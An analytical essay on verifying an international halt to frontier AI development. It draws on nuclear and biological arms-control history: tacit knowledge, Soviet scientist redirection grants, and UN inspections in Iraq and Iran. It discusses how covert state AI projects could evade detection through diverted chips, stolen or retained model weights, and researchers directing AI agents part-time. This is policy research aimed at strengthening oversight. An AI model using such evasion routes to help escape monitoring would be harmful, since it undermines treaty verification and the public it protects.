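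*Introducing Plan A*, an article on the website Astral Codex Ten, reports that the AI Futures Project's researchers think governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC. A reader commenting on the project's *Plan A*, a post about further research, quotes a related estimate from a supplement to the scenario. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both sides acted competently, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 per cent interval) without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but a reply points out that this figure does not yet allow for detection.

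That would be a very large covert project, with almost 100,000 times the 16 H100-equivalents that the 2025 draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The standard of unambiguous evidence is also demanding, since an insider's uncorroborated word would presumably not meet it, though it might help the United States decide where to look. In the same post, the AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The post gives no leak rate for the people involved.

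The team's best guess is that a tenfold reduction in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times, so the people involved would have to keep the secret for longer. Suppose that a 20-person project with ample chips would need one year. With a tenth of the chips it would need about six, and at a leak rate of 1 per cent per person per year, the chance of a disclosure would rise from 18 to 70 per cent. Across the 80 per cent interval, it would be between 50 and 80 per cent. Controls on chips could therefore make human sources more useful, by giving a small number of people more time to disclose the project.

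The delay would be shorter if the covert project could copy better methods from the open ones. According to the reply to the reader, the AI Futures Project's scenario limits progress in methods more strictly than growth in compute partly because methods spread to covert projects and chips do not. Stolen model weights would help a covert project even more. One of the questions the post lists as needing more work is whether governments will be able to tell early on if such theft is preventable.

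## Where research know-how is held: in people, in records or in model weights

The more of a laboratory's research ability a model's weights contain, the more a thief gains by copying them. If most of that ability is the researchers' own skill, the thief still has to find people with similar skill. A verifier that watches researchers will miss research ability that lies mostly in the weights.

Arms control has usually relied on the assumption that people carry much of a country's ability to make weapons. Governments have restricted scientists' travel, paid them to stay out of weapons work and sometimes killed them. These measures would achieve little if a state could replace a scientist with a manual. The history of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, suggests that it often can't. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the machine, but according to Dennis,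 in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, only people who had already built a cyclotron managed to build one elsewhere. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate.

### The tacit-knowledge thesis

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the world could partly forget how to make nuclear weapons. Documents preserve explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, but tacit knowledge dies out if nobody practises it and passes it on. If weapons design stopped for perhaps two generations, a state with all the old documents would still have to reinvent part of the bomb.

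MacKenzie gives the evidence at length in *Knowing Machines*, a collection that includes a version of the article. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of a bomb. By 1945 Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. The basic physics had been fairly clear from the start, but practical tasks, such as moulding high explosive without cracks or bubbles, were far harder than the physicists had expected.

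MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but said the programs left out major pieces of the physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Knowing when to distrust the program took judgement, and a physicist needed about five years at the laboratory to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write this judgement down in a classified textbook and failed.

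Few people had the know-how to design nuclear weapons. One interviewee put the number of good American designers in the late 1980s at about fifty. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that Linton Brooks, who headed the agency responsible for American warheads, said in 2005 that one bus could carry everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment. Simulations have since replaced explosive tests, but senior managers quoted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* still say that the reliability of the weapons ultimately depends on expert judgement.

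Attempts to copy the atomic bomb also suggest that documents don't hold all the know-how needed to build one. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and still took five years. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and spent several years mastering it.

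Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found similar obstacles in biological weapons programmes, including small ones such as those of South Africa and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody. In her later book of the same title, she draws on interviews with former participants in the American and Soviet programmes and argues that such projects rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend.

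She also found that secrecy makes the problem worse by restricting how knowledge spreads within a programme. A covert AI project could avoid much of this effect, because its managers could give the same notes to a thousand AI agents without telling any more people about the project.

### Bombs built without experienced designers

The Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs with little personal contact with anyone who had designed one, and their first tests worked. MacKenzie concedes that this seems at first to count against the thesis, but replies that each country took longer than the Manhattan Project and had to solve many of the same practical problems again.

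The time they took is weak evidence, though. These countries also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which would have taken years even with the best designers, and MacKenzie accepts that nobody can separate that delay from the one caused by a lack of tacit knowledge. His interviewees also had a reason to stress their own judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing. And most countries that went on from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States, so tacit knowledge may matter less once a programme has its first success.

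In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Its assessors judged the design credible. However, the physicists did not have to build the bomb, and most programmes have struggled at that stage.

New programmes can also find skilled people outside the weapons business. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where recent programmes got their workforce if they weren't hiring unemployed Soviet designers. Some of those workers probably came from the civilian nuclear industry, where engineers learn to handle uranium and plutonium and to predict how neutrons behave in them.

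Skill can also be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, a laboratory could make it work only if one particular technician with "golden hands" did it. Laboratories now buy a machine. But Iraq still had no settled bomb design by 1991, although it had bought vacuum furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras and had thoroughly collected the relevant literature. One inspector feared that a bomb built to the latest design might go off if it fell from a desk.

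Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. This fits the historical record better than the view that blueprints are enough to build a weapon, or the strong view that weapons would be uninvented if tacit knowledge were lost.

### The killings of Iranian scientists

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran and killed many of its nuclear scientists. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said at least 14 had died and that losing the whole group had set the nuclear programme back by years. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, said strikes could not destroy knowledge Iran had built up over decades. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation official, expected a new generation of PhD students to work things out from the surviving blueprints.

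Outsiders can hardly settle this by watching the programme, because Israel and the United States also bombed the enrichment plants. Any delay could come from the killings or the bombing. An earlier killing is no easier to interpret. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's past weapons work, was shot dead in November 2020 in an attack that most observers attribute to Israel. Five months later Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Enrichment evidently did not depend on him, but his expertise was in turning the material into a weapon.

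On the tacit-knowledge view, the length of the delay depends on who had worked with whom. American intelligence agencies believe that Iran halted its organised weapons programme in 2003, so anyone with practical experience from that period was well into their career by 2025. If the dead had trained younger colleagues, Iran may have lost only months. If they alone remembered how the old experiments went, their successors would have to repeat some of them. The published death toll isn't enough to tell which is the case.

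Killing scientists also removes people inspectors might have interviewed and gives the government a strong reason to hide the survivors' names. A treaty that set up a register of AI researchers would have to address the same fear, because a state that expected such attacks might see the register as a list of targets.

### Four holders of AI know-how

An AI laboratory's know-how is partly in its people's judgement, partly in its written records and code, and partly in the weights of its trained models. The rest is in the teams and routines that use all of these, together with the compute they run on.

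| Holder | Can others copy it? | Can it move? | Can a verifier question it? | Does it fade? | Can someone destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's judgement | Slowly, by working alongside them | Yes, when they travel | Yes, but they may refuse or lie | Yes, without practice | Yes, though others may relearn it |
| Records and code | Yes, in minutes | Yes | Only by searching them | No, but readers may lose the context | Only by erasing every copy |
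| Trained weights | Yes, exactly | Yes, on a drive | Yes, by running the model, which may answer wrongly | No | Only by erasing every copy |
| Organisation and compute | No, others must rebuild it | Slowly and visibly | Yes, through staff and inspections | Yes, as people leave | Yes, by dispersing staff or removing chips |

Records are less permanent than they look. Gusterson (2005) describes weapons scientists trying to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades. However, Scher notes that secrets about AI methods are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. An engineer might remember the essential point of one in a sentence, so searching her luggage would not reveal it.

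Weights are bulkier but still easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Developers can try to train a dangerous skill out of a model, but Scher warns that current methods are not robust. Retraining one copy also leaves any other copies unchanged.

The organisation is the hardest of the four to copy or hide. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the whole system is dismantled. For AI, the equivalent would be dealing with the chips, the files and the teams together.

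### What a model can do without its makers

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can have it write code, run experiments and summarise published literature without its makers' help. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that language models may soon supply expertise that nuclear programmes have had to get from skilled staff. In their worst case, frontier systems could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. They also cite Montgomery, who is more sceptical and expects states to have trouble fitting new technologies into their programmes.

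Know-how ought to be easier to capture in records or model weights for AI research than for bomb-making. Much of the tacit skill in weapons work was manual or visual. At one American plant, workers judged by eye whether a metal surface was clean enough to bond, because no instrument did it as well. Most AI experiments, by contrast, consist of code, and a computer outputs the result.

The skill of choosing what to work on is harder to hand over. Researchers call it taste, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described how doctoral students learn it partly by watching their adviser's face while proposing ideas. The early experiment in which AI systems picked the better of two ideas tested only part of this skill.

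Nuclear weapons designers relied on judgement because full tests were rare and expensive. Small AI experiments are cheap, so a model could learn from thousands of them, but a full-sized training run may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a laboratory does only a few. Researchers learn from these large runs which small-scale successes will hold up in a large model. Because only a handful of laboratories have carried out such runs, this skill will probably stay with people longer than coding will. It could still pass into a model's weights if a laboratory trained the model on the full record of its past experiments, including failures.

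A model's weights also stay fixed while it works. A person who spends a year on a problem gets better at it, but an AI agent depends on notes for anything learned since its model was last trained. An automated project would therefore have to write down many of its lessons, and others could copy or steal those notes.

### Unpublished methods

Weights are the product of a training method, but they do not contain a description of it. To run the model, someone who has the weights also needs to know its basic design. Knowing the design is not enough to work out the choice of training data, the order of the training stages or the many settings that engineers adjusted.

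DeepSeek's R1 shows the difference between having a model's weights and being able to train a similar model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper outlining how it had trained the model, but kept back the training data and code. Anyone could run R1 the same day, but engineers at Hugging Face who wanted to train a similar model from scratch had to start a project to reconstruct the missing parts.

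A model could describe its laboratory's secret methods if its training data included the laboratory's internal documents or code. Otherwise, an agent working inside the laboratory can learn about these methods only from files it is given access to, and a thief who takes only the weights does not get that information. The thief may not need it, because with enough chips he could train the stolen model further using published methods, or have it look for substitutes for the secret ones.

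Knowing that something is possible also helps. MacKenzie points out that later bomb programmes saved a great deal of effort because their scientists knew from the start that both plutonium and uranium bombs worked. A stolen model helps in the same way, because it proves that some method produces a model that good.

### A state that dismisses its researchers

Suppose a state dismisses all 500 of its AI researchers, closes their laboratories and gives up its large data centres. It keeps one copy of its best model's weights and a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the 2025 draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

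The cluster has enough memory to run the model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, and a trillion parameters at one byte each need about 1,000. If engineers compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, the model fits on eight chips and leaves the other eight for experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that the first eight can run 50 agents at once. Running day and night, the agents would work 8,400 hours a week, compared with 20,000 for 500 people working 40 hours each.

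The agents would have very little computing power for experiments. Barnett found that many past innovations needed only about as much as eight H100s provide, but here 50 agents would share that amount. If the state used to have 100,000 H100s for research, it has kept about one in 6,000. It could collect promising ideas but could not test them at full scale or train a successor to its model. Giving up the data centres therefore sets back its research more than dismissing the researchers does.

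How much research ability the state loses through the dismissals depends on the model. If its agents can do the engineering but choose badly among ideas, the state has no one to direct their work and might get many competent experiments that lead nowhere. Rehiring five of the 500, who still live in the country and remember what they were doing, could largely solve that. If the agents can also choose well, the state can still do all of the research, but very slowly.

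The state may also have lost its unpublished methods, provided it erased the code and records. But those files would fit on the same drive as the weights, and a verifier could not easily confirm that nobody had kept a copy.

Dismissing the same 500 employees in 2016 would have eliminated nearly all the research know-how outside the records, because no model could do research then. Today the dismissals look more like a pause, which would not become much more permanent with time. The researchers' skills would fade over the years, but the weights in a stored copy of the model would not change. An old model normally loses value as better ones appear, but a worldwide halt would prevent that, so the copy would remain close to the best model in existence. Perhaps only the person who made the copy could tell a verifier that the model still existed, although all 500 former employees could say that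 it once had.

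## Paying and redirecting weapons scientists

A government that closes its AI laboratories leaves many skilled people without jobs, and another government may want to hire them. The United States and its allies faced the same problem with weapons scientists when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. They paid the scientists to do civilian research in their own countries, which also gave foreign officials regular contact with institutes that had once been secret. A proposed AI treaty cites this arrangement as a precedent.

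### The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv

In 1991 the US Congress funded what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It paid mainly to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, but officials also worried about the people who had built them. By October 1996, staff at one leading Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had gone five months without pay, according to *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011). When their salaries arrived, they averaged about $30 a month.

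The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. A year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to set up a similar centre in Kyiv, and the two centres began funding projects in 1994 and 1995. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the centres had received $328.5 million for projects by March 2001, including $159.3 million from the American government and $104.6 million from the European Union. By then they had employed about 21,000 senior weapons scientists, out of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 at the time of the Soviet collapse.

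A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. The work included developing anticancer drugs, making reactors safer and cleaning up pollution. American officials screened out proposals with military uses. For example, they rejected a proposal for a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads.

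In 1994 the US Department of Energy started a separate scheme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which brought in American companies to create permanent jobs for weapons scientists. According to Weiner, the United States spent more than $1.2 billion on all such programmes between 1991 and 2008.

### What foreign governments learned

Teams applying for a grant had to say who would do the work and where, and their government had to certify the senior members' weapons experience. By the end of 2000 the State Department had funded 590 projects at 431 institutes, so it knew where thousands of weapons scientists worked.

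The centres' staff spent at least one day at the institute during each project. They interviewed scientists in confidence, checked timesheets and looked at results. They also spoke to team members about once a week, often because someone needed equipment or was arranging a trip to a conference. Each American-funded project also had a Western collaborator who understood the subject and might visit the institute or host the scientists abroad.

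The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker wrote in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) that joint projects had given American scientists unprecedented access to once top-secret biological laboratories. He saw the Moscow centre's work as a new type of arms control that relied on scientific collaboration instead of formal verification.

However, this contact covered only the work that the grants paid for. Three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 spent 100 days or fewer on them, and the centres had no right to check what they did for the rest of the year. The agreements did not prohibit Russian physicists from also doing nuclear weapons research for Russia. Inspectors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, which left time to hide problems.

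The host government also decided which proposals could go forward. Four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, so the State Department had no access to their senior scientists. The institutes' absence gave foreign governments a reason to examine them more closely, although Russia might have been protecting legitimate defence secrets.

### Did the grants keep scientists at home?

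Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes to test whether the grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile governments. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, gives the share as 12 per cent among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among those who had not.

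The grants may not have caused all of that difference, because donors did not award them at random. The successful applicants may already have had better prospects or warmer feelings towards the West. They may also have given the answer they thought their sponsors wanted. The State Department's science centre programme had paid for the survey, which was meant to evaluate that programme. The Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed many of the nuclear weapons scientists who worried Western governments most.

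A conference version of the study, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that grants from Russian sources did not make scientists less willing to work in these countries, which suggests that money was only part of the explanation. Western grants may simply have been larger, but they also brought contact with foreign colleagues, which could have given scientists more to lose by going to Iran.

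Probably few of the scientists who said they would consider such a job ever took one. Iran reportedly offered former bioweapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, while the Moscow centre's grants were worth $400 to $700. Most refused Iran's offers, though Russian scientists said at least five colleagues had gone. Tucker thought few Russians wanted to leave their families and friends for an alien culture, even for more money. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that tens of thousands of weapons workers left their laboratories to become traders or handymen in Russian cities, and that few had sold secrets.

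It is therefore hard to say what the grants prevented. GAO told Congress that the effect of American aid on scientists' motives was inherently difficult to assess. The grants could still have been worthwhile if they stopped only a few people. A National Academies Press review of the centre pointed out that one or two scientists like Klaus Fuchs could do real damage, but it also admitted that the centre could not by itself prevent determined espionage. A scientist could engage in what Tucker called "moonlighting by modem", staying in Russia and collecting a grant while helping a foreign weapons programme by email.

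### Subsidies for the wrong people

Some of the money went to people who had never worked on weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reports that 54 per cent of the 6,453 participants paid through 97 of the Energy Department's projects had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. One project's proposal named 27 people, but 152 eventually received payments. Russia refused to provide scientists' résumés, so donors could do little to check who the participants were.

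About 15 per cent of the participants were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. The auditors interviewed officials at 22 institutes, and those at 10 of them said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. GAO considered this contrary to the programme's purpose, and it suggests that donors were subsidising institutes as well as redirecting individuals. But Ball and Gerber found that younger scientists were more willing than older ones to work for the four states, and that weapons experience made no difference. Paying younger scientists may not have been a waste if older colleagues had passed on what they knew.

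The Energy Department also claimed to have helped create 2,790 lasting private jobs. Nearly a third were part-time, and the auditors could not confirm the existence of many of the others. Weiner agrees that the programmes created few lasting jobs, although she credits them with supporting some scientists through the worst years of the early 1990s. She mainly blames the American departments, which defined success to suit their own needs.

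Russia's interest faded as its economy recovered. In August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the Moscow centre, and in 2011 the government said it would withdraw by 2015. By then the centre had awarded more than $850 million and funded about 76,000 scientists. According to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, the Russian government thought the centre had served its purpose. Russian officials had also long worried that it exposed the country to military and commercial espionage, so the contact that foreign governments valued was probably one reason Russia withdrew.

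In 2004 the Energy Department extended its scheme to Iraq, where an American-led invasion had overthrown the government, and to Libya, which had agreed to give up its weapons programmes. GAO found that 97 per cent of the money spent on the Libyan projects up to May 2007 had gone to American national laboratories for management and oversight, so a small scheme can evidently cost far more to run than it pays scientists.

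### A similar scheme for AI researchers

*Article IX* is part of the annotated treaty published online with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its notes cite the Moscow centre, but its clauses do not create a fund or set salaries. They do identify former restricted researchers and people in neighbouring fields, whom such a fund would most naturally pay.

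These people could work on permitted applications or help build the verification system. Scher says that several verification methods need urgent research, especially ways to check what chips are doing. People who have run large training projects would be well suited to that work, but they would also learn how to evade the checks.

A grant would help a verifier much as it did in Russia. The recipient would report where she worked and on what, and would regularly meet project staff. The treaty's employment tracking could supply the information about her work without a grant, but it would give her little reason to cooperate or to mention a suspicious job offer.

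Grants would be less attractive to AI researchers than they were to Russian physicists. A Russian who worked the full 220 days a year on a grant could earn about $4,800, roughly five and a half times the average wage. The same multiple of the average American wage, about $70,000, would be $385,000, which would be a pay cut for many researchers at leading AI companies. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Paying $385,000 to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies would cost $1.9 billion a year, more than the United States spent on all its programmes for former Soviet weapons scientists in 17 years.

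A ban would reduce the size of the grants needed, because investors would withdraw and legal salaries would fall. The grants would then have to compete with offers from covert projects, but the example of the Russian scientists who turned down Iran suggests that they might not have to match those offers. However, those scientists would have had to move abroad, while a researcher could join her own government's project without moving.

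I think the analogy is weakest here. The Moscow centre was meant to keep Russian scientists from working for other governments, an aim Russia shared. But the partners in an AI treaty would worry mainly about each other's governments. A researcher invited into a secret national project might consider it her duty to join, and could keep drawing her grant as cover. Ball reported that the Russian scientists generally put their country's interests above their own. Redirection would probably work better against a state outside the treaty that was trying to recruit researchers from member states.

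### Redirection when a project needs few people

Automation would make redirection less effective even if the grants did change researchers' minds. Suppose that 5,000 people have the necessary skills and that the survey's percentages apply to them. (The survey asked about working for foreign states, so the real percentages could be very different.) Without grants, 1,250 people (25 per cent) would consider joining a covert project. With grants, 600 (12 per cent) would. A project that needed 500 researchers would have to recruit five out of every six of the 600, and would have great trouble finding them without alerting anyone else. If AI systems did 95 per cent of the work and the project needed only 25 people, it would have 24 potential recruits for each place.

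Part-time grants would offer even less assurance. A Russian scientist who moonlighted could sell only his own spare time, but an AI researcher could spend an evening giving instructions to AI agents that then worked all week. A verifier who knew that she spent 100 days a year on a medical project would still know little about how much restricted research she could direct.

Redirection would also have no effect on copied models, which others could use whether or not the makers had accepted grants.

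### Limiting the models instead

For AI systems, the nearest equivalent to redirecting scientists is to limit the development and spread of models that can do restricted research. Scher suggests first preventing anyone from training them. A treaty might, for example, limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors would check the data and try to bring out hidden abilities, partly by training the model further. But Scher says nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do, so a low score would not prove that the model was safe to release.

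Such rules would also need to take effect before capable models existed. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, and limits on training future models would not remove that ability from existing ones.

The next defence would be to stop capable models from spreading. Companies could protect model weights better, and governments could restrict the publication of weights. As a precedent, Scher cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which several dozen states coordinate export controls. Certain hacking software was added to its control list in 2013. He doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. That is a serious weakness, because a treaty partner would worry most about such states. In addition, a state whose own companies had developed a capable model would not need to steal one.

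Inspectors could also require chips to run only approved models. A covert project could evade this rule by using unmonitored chips. Scher notes that the closest precedent, technology meant to block unauthorised use of digital media and software, has a poor record.

A limit on models can also fail more suddenly than a grant scheme. If one grant recipient in ten joined a covert project, the other nine would still be doing other work, but every covert project with enough chips could use a capable model once a single copy leaked.

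### Is redirection still worth paying for?

If only a few people remained essential, paying them generously would not cost much. David Luan would trust at most 150 people to develop a frontier model, and paying each of them $2 million a year would cost $300 million. AI companies know who led their past training runs, so a treaty could require them to supply names. But an automated project might depend more on an obscure engineer who was good at directing AI agents. Donors who paid weapons scientists in Russia often struggled to tell whether they were paying the right people.

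Grants could also preserve dangerous skills. Much of a researcher's tacit knowledge fades without practice, which a grant for closely related work would provide. American officials had a similar concern about Russian institutes, some of which might have cut back their research without foreign money. Work further from frontier AI would avoid this problem, but fewer researchers might want to do it.

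I think contact with the scientists is a better reason to pay them. The two science centres spent about $15,600 per senior scientist up to March 2001, including equipment and the pay of junior colleagues. In return, foreign governments got interviews, visits and frequent conversations as well as civilian research. Not all the recipients would have to be essential to a covert project, because a recruiter would probably approach several people for each position.

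Suppose a project has to fill 25 places, two people refuse for every one who accepts, and half of those who refuse are on grants. If each of these 25 grant recipients has a 5 per cent chance of telling the verifier about the offer, the chance that at least one will is 72 per cent. For a project with only five places, the chance falls to 23 per cent. These rates are invented, and a careful recruiter would avoid people on grants, but contact with grant recipients could remain useful even after redirecting scientists no longer limits the supply of skilled people.

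A rich country would have little financial reason to accept contact between its scientists and foreign officials. Russia admitted foreign officials when it could not pay its scientists properly, and withdrew from the arrangement after its finances improved. The United States and China could each pay their own researchers and keep the other's officials away. A treaty would therefore have to require contact, perhaps through a jointly run centre that approved projects and visited funding recipients in both countries.

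## Interviews with scientists and challenge inspections

A treaty can require scientists to answer inspectors' questions, whether or not a foreign government pays for their work. Inspectors questioned weapons scientists most extensively in Iraq between 1991 and 2003. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles there until 1998, and its successor, UNMOVIC, took over this work in November 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear weapons.

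### How an interview produces evidence

Interviews can give inspectors leads on a secret weapons programme when one scientist's account conflicts with another's or with a document, or when a scientist mentions a colleague, building or purchase that inspectors can check. Such leads are more common than unprompted admissions, which are rare.

The investigation of Iraq's work on VX, a nerve agent, combined several kinds of evidence. Purchase records showed that Iraq had acquired large quantities of the ingredients, and former suppliers helped confirm this. Interviews with Iraqi scientists and technicians exposed gaps in the official account, because inspectors already knew enough to notice what the answers left out. Defectors gave information on how Iraq had turned VX into a weapon. In 1997 inspectors found chemical traces of VX on production equipment. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*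 concludes that only such a combination could have produced indisputable evidence.

Less well-prepared interviewers learned little. According to UNMOVIC, inspectors often asked vague questions in the hope that a reply would give them a lead, but this did not work. Many interpreters came from other Arab countries and could miss local expressions or technical terms. Some recordings were unintelligible, and interviewers who compared notes afterwards found that they had understood the same answers very differently. Two scientists might therefore appear to contradict each other only because inspectors had misunderstood their answers.

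Inspectors also had to phrase their questions carefully, because a scientist who made a mistake or accidentally embarrassed the government could be in danger.

### Iraq's concealment and Hussein Kamel's defection

Iraq accepted inspections under the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), an agreement made in May 1991 gave inspectors the right to interview people, copy records and visit any site without notice. Iraq soon obstructed them. In June someone fired shots to stop a nuclear team from photographing trucks, and in September the Iraqis held another team in a car park for four days. Official escorts, known as minders, could delay a convoy for hours or lead it away from its destination. The government also did not always produce the people inspectors asked to interview.

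Iraq made its later denials harder to believe by destroying weapons in secret. In March 1992 it admitted that it had not declared more than 24,000 chemical munitions and 92 banned missiles, which it said it had already destroyed. It had also destroyed many of the records, so inspectors could not tell how much was left.

In December 1994 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, reported that Iraq disclosed information only when inspectors confronted it with evidence. He was already concerned about biological weapons. Inspectors had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

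A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials then took Ekéus to a chicken farm belonging to Kamel, where he found a large store of weapons documents. The officials also admitted to a larger VX programme, a wider biological programme, domestic production of missile engines and experiments with radiological weapons. In a letter that August, Iraq acknowledged that it had deliberately tried to hide banned items and documents.

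Many of these disclosures came from officials in Baghdad, who had to assume that Kamel would tell the inspectors what he knew. So a well-placed defector can be useful even before anyone questions him, if his government is hiding something and knows that he knows about it.

UNSCOM now relied more on interviews and document searches, and less on checking Iraq's declarations. In March 1997 a special team inspected 17 sites, many belonging to the security services, to find out how the concealment worked. Iraq responded over the following months by expelling American inspectors and withdrawing cooperation, and UNSCOM left in December 1998.

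### A true denial that inspectors could not confirm

Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons on his orders. UNSCOM kept the interview confidential, and it became public only in early 2003. That March, Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds* criticized President Bush and Prime Minister Blair for still citing Kamel to build support for war. By then nobody could question him again, because members of his own clan had killed him within days of his return to Iraq in February 1996.

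Kamel was broadly right. Inspectors could check his information about past programmes against documents and equipment, but his claim that the weapons were gone rested largely on his word. He could know that he had given an order without knowing whether everyone had obeyed it. UNMOVIC says that proving such a negative is often impossible. It contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors to check. Iraq also doubted that honesty would be rewarded. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), an American-led mission that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reports that Iraq associated inspectors with continued economic sanctions.

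When inspections resumed in November 2002, the Security Council had given UNMOVIC and the IAEA the right to interview people privately inside or outside Iraq. In January 2003 Iraq effectively ruled out interviews abroad, according to a Washington Post report relayed in *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003). Few scientists would speak privately at home either. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on 7 March that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted on its terms, seven of them in the previous week.

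These refusals were hard to interpret. A scientist who was hiding weapons would want an official in the room, but a scientist with nothing to hide might also want one there, to confirm later that he had been loyal. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites but had too little time to pursue many of the questions they raised. It left on 18 March, two days before the invasion began.

Scientists told investigators more after Saddam fell. In 2004 they admitted to the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) that they had destroyed bulk biological agent at a site Iraq had never declared. They had reportedly poured it away near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid to tell him. An inspector who detected this lie in 2002 could reasonably have suspected a hidden stockpile, although the scientists were hiding a mistake from Saddam. The UN inspection body, UNMOVIC, later judged that much of what Iraq had declared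 after 1995 was accurate.

### Iran's refusal over Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

Iran refused to let IAEA inspectors interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the man they most wanted to question. They had asked to interview him about the Physics Research Centre, which he used to head. The UN Security Council recorded the refusal in March 2007, when it added him to its sanctions list.

The IAEA never interviewed Fakhrizadeh. It used documents, interviews with other people and intelligence from member states to conclude in December 2015 that Iran had made a coordinated effort towards a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003. Fakhrizadeh's assassination in 2020 ended any chance of learning what he knew about the decisions behind that work or who had given the orders.

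Iran may have refused the interview to hide a programme, but it also had reason to fear for the scientist's life. Assassins had killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and an interview could have helped a foreign intelligence service identify his colleagues.

### Interview and challenge rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors a written right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher cites this right as a precedent for interviewing AI researchers. But representatives of the inspected state must be present, which makes minders part of the normal procedure. They may object to questions they consider irrelevant, although inspectors can report a refusal to answer.

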